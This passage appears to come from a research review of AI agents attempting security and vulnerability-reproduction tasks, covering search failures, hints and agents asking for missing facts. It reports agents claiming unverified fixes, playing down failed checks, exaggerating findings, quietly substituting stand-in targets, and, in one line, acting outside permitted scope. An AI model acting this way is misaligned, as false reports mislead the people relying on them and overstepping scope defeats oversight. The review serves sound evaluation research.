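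Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 5 of 15 runs. In nine of the ten failed runs, it had never seen the value it needed, so the overall score is weak evidence that it had trouble remembering or reusing the value. In one of these nine runs, the agent repeatedly tried to log in through SSH, a remote login service, without credentials, and didn't explore the web services, where it could have found what it needed. Shao and colleagues saw similar behaviour in other runs but don't give a count.

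The researchers tested this explanation on 92 new versions of the task. In one run of each version, the agent received a hint about which services used web requests and which used SSH. In a matched run, it received a message of the same length with no useful information. The researchers later repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, and a few pairs of runs were excluded because of technical failures.

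| Result | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the value, with the hint | 83 of 87 (95.4%) | 72 of 91 (79.1%) |
| Saw the value, with the neutral message | 57 of 87 (65.5%) | 90 of 91 (98.9%) |
| Completed the task, with the hint | 82 of 87 (94.3%) | 28 of 91 (30.8%) |
| Completed the task, with the neutral message | 56 of 87 (64.4%) | 40 of 91 (44.0%) |

The hint helped the older model greatly, which is good evidence that the model had lacked this information. With the newer model, the hint reduced the share of runs in which the model saw the value by about 20 percentage points. The newer model also completed fewer tasks with the hint, but that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

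Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always found the value without help but then often failed in a later step, and Shao and colleagues don't identify why. They kept all the settings from the first experiment, including a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, which might suit a newer model less well, but they didn't test this. Whatever the cause, a hint that fixes one model's problem may not help its successor.

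Agents can switch approaches when an alternative is available. In another of the group's tasks, some runs blocked the agent's preferred approach but left a working fallback. All 30 runs with the two Gemini 2.5 models succeeded. This was easier than having to discover, without being told, that a password or a firmware file exists.

### Scattered and narrow searches

In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the security companies Wiz Research and Irregular tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten artificial websites. The agents solved nine of the ten challenges when given a single site as the target. When they received only the domain that hosted all the sites, they solved fewer, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and were less likely to follow up promising leads.

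Partial information misdirected an agent in a real investigation. The investigators gave it three directories they had already found on a server, and it spent about an hour and 500 tool calls on them without success. A human investigator then searched for other directories and found the exposed page in about five minutes.

This comparison favors the human, who had watched the agent fail and so knew that the three directories were probably a dead end. It is also a single case, and Wiz Research and Irregular don't count how often agents searched too widely or too narrowly. Still, it shows a risk in giving an agent some of the facts, because the agent may treat them as the limits of its search.

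Research on ordinary programming suggests that long searches are not a problem in themselves. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 coding-agent trajectories. Longer runs failed more often overall, but less often once the researchers controlled for task difficulty. Gathering context and checking results distinguished successful runs from failed ones.

### Giving up, guessing and claiming success

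Shi and colleagues examined 200 random trajectories of Claude Opus 4.5 from their tests on finding and repairing flaws. Some agents gave up after a few ideas failed, often because the description of the flaw lacked detail. Others sent arbitrary inputs to the program without analysing it, especially when they hadn't understood the code. Some claimed a successful repair without verifying it, or emphasised the steps that had worked and played down the checks that had failed.

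The paper doesn't give counts for these behaviours or explain how the researchers chose the labels, so it shows that the behaviours occur but not how common they are. It is also unclear which descriptions the agents had, since the end-to-end task is supposed to provide only the code and the build environment.

Wiz Research and Irregular likewise found that, without a clear sign of success, agents reported more false positives and exaggerated minor findings, but they give no counts either. This suggests that withholding the success criterion from an agent reproducing a vulnerability could increase false claims, even if the agent has everything else it needs.

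Better counts exist for guessed answers. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, analysed 1,435 attempts at security puzzles in which the agent has to find a secret string, the flag. In 127 cases, the correct flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning instead of in output from the target. Human reviewers examined them all:

| Source of the flag | Cases |
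|---|---|
| Worked out by reasoning | 115 |
| Recalled from training | 9 |
| Leaked from the context of the run | 1 |
| Guessed | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 |

Agents therefore very rarely guessed a flag correctly. But the analysis covers only correct flags, so it doesn't measure how often agents made up wrong ones. A made-up password or file path would be even harder to notice, because it would only cause another failed request.

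In the same study, only 62% to 87% of correct flags, depending on the benchmark, came with evidence of an actual attack, so a check of the final answer alone can miss whether the agent carried one out. Two language models labelled the runs. Security researchers who reviewed a sample of 92 runs without seeing the labels agreed with 93.5% of the labels for genuine attacks and 86.7% of those for flags without a demonstrated attack. A flag without a demonstrated attack is not necessarily a false claim, since some puzzles leave the flag where anyone can read it.

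Agents in some 2026 cyber tests also acted outside the scope that the testers had permitted.

### Asking for the missing fact

None of these security studies tests whether an agent would ask for what it lacks. The agents worked unattended, so nobody could answer their questions. They could still report what was missing at the end, but the scoring gave them little reason to. In ReproBench, a genuine attempt to run the firmware can earn partial credit even if it fails. But an agent that then stops and accurately reports the failure scores no higher for the last two phases than one that attacks a stand-in after the same failed attempt.

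The closest controlled evidence comes from ordinary computer tasks, so it applies to vulnerability reproduction only by analogy. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 tasks, such as setting folder permissions and producing reports from access logs. Each task has one version with full instructions and six in which the goal, the constraints or the context (facts such as which files to use and how to submit the result) are missing or ambiguous. Five models in four agent frameworks produced 20,160 runs.

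Unclear goals reduced the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points. Unclear context led to the highest token use, about 66,600 more tokens per run than with full instructions, without improving success. This is consistent with the agent searching for a missing fact instead of stopping. Unclear constraints hardly affected completion, but the share of runs that obeyed all the constraints fell by 73 percentage points. Part of that drop was inevitable because the scoring included rules the agent was never given.

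Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to identify the runs in which an agent asked for information or permission, and they audited its labels. Nobody answered the agents' requests. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each such run with that agent's average result on the fully specified task.

By this estimate, answering the agents' questions would have let them finish some of the unfinished work, but most of the broken constraints would still have been broken. Since a fully informed agent obeys the rules much more often, this implies that in most runs that broke a constraint, the agent had not asked any questions. The agents apparently asked more readily when they couldn't proceed than when they could proceed wrongly. Simulation substitution is similar, because an agent that can write its own server can always proceed.

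The rate of asking and the estimated benefit both varied more between frameworks than between models. This is another reason to doubt conclusions about models' default behaviour drawn from a test with a single framework.

The analogy to vulnerability reproduction is limited because the user in these tasks knows the missing fact, and the agent often can't find it any other way. An agent reproducing a vulnerability can often recover the fact itself, and the person who assigned the work may not know it. For this reason, *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarifying questions in programming, treats the user's ability to answer as a separate issue.

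A direct test would be fairly simple to build. The researchers could give an agent a copy of Bookrail with registration off and no access to the server's files. A simulated colleague would have the librarian's password and reveal it only if the agent asks. The researchers could count how often the agent asks, reports that the password is missing, guesses a password or attacks a replica. A second copy, with registration on and new accounts set to the librarian role, would show whether the agent also asks for access when it could easily get it by registering.
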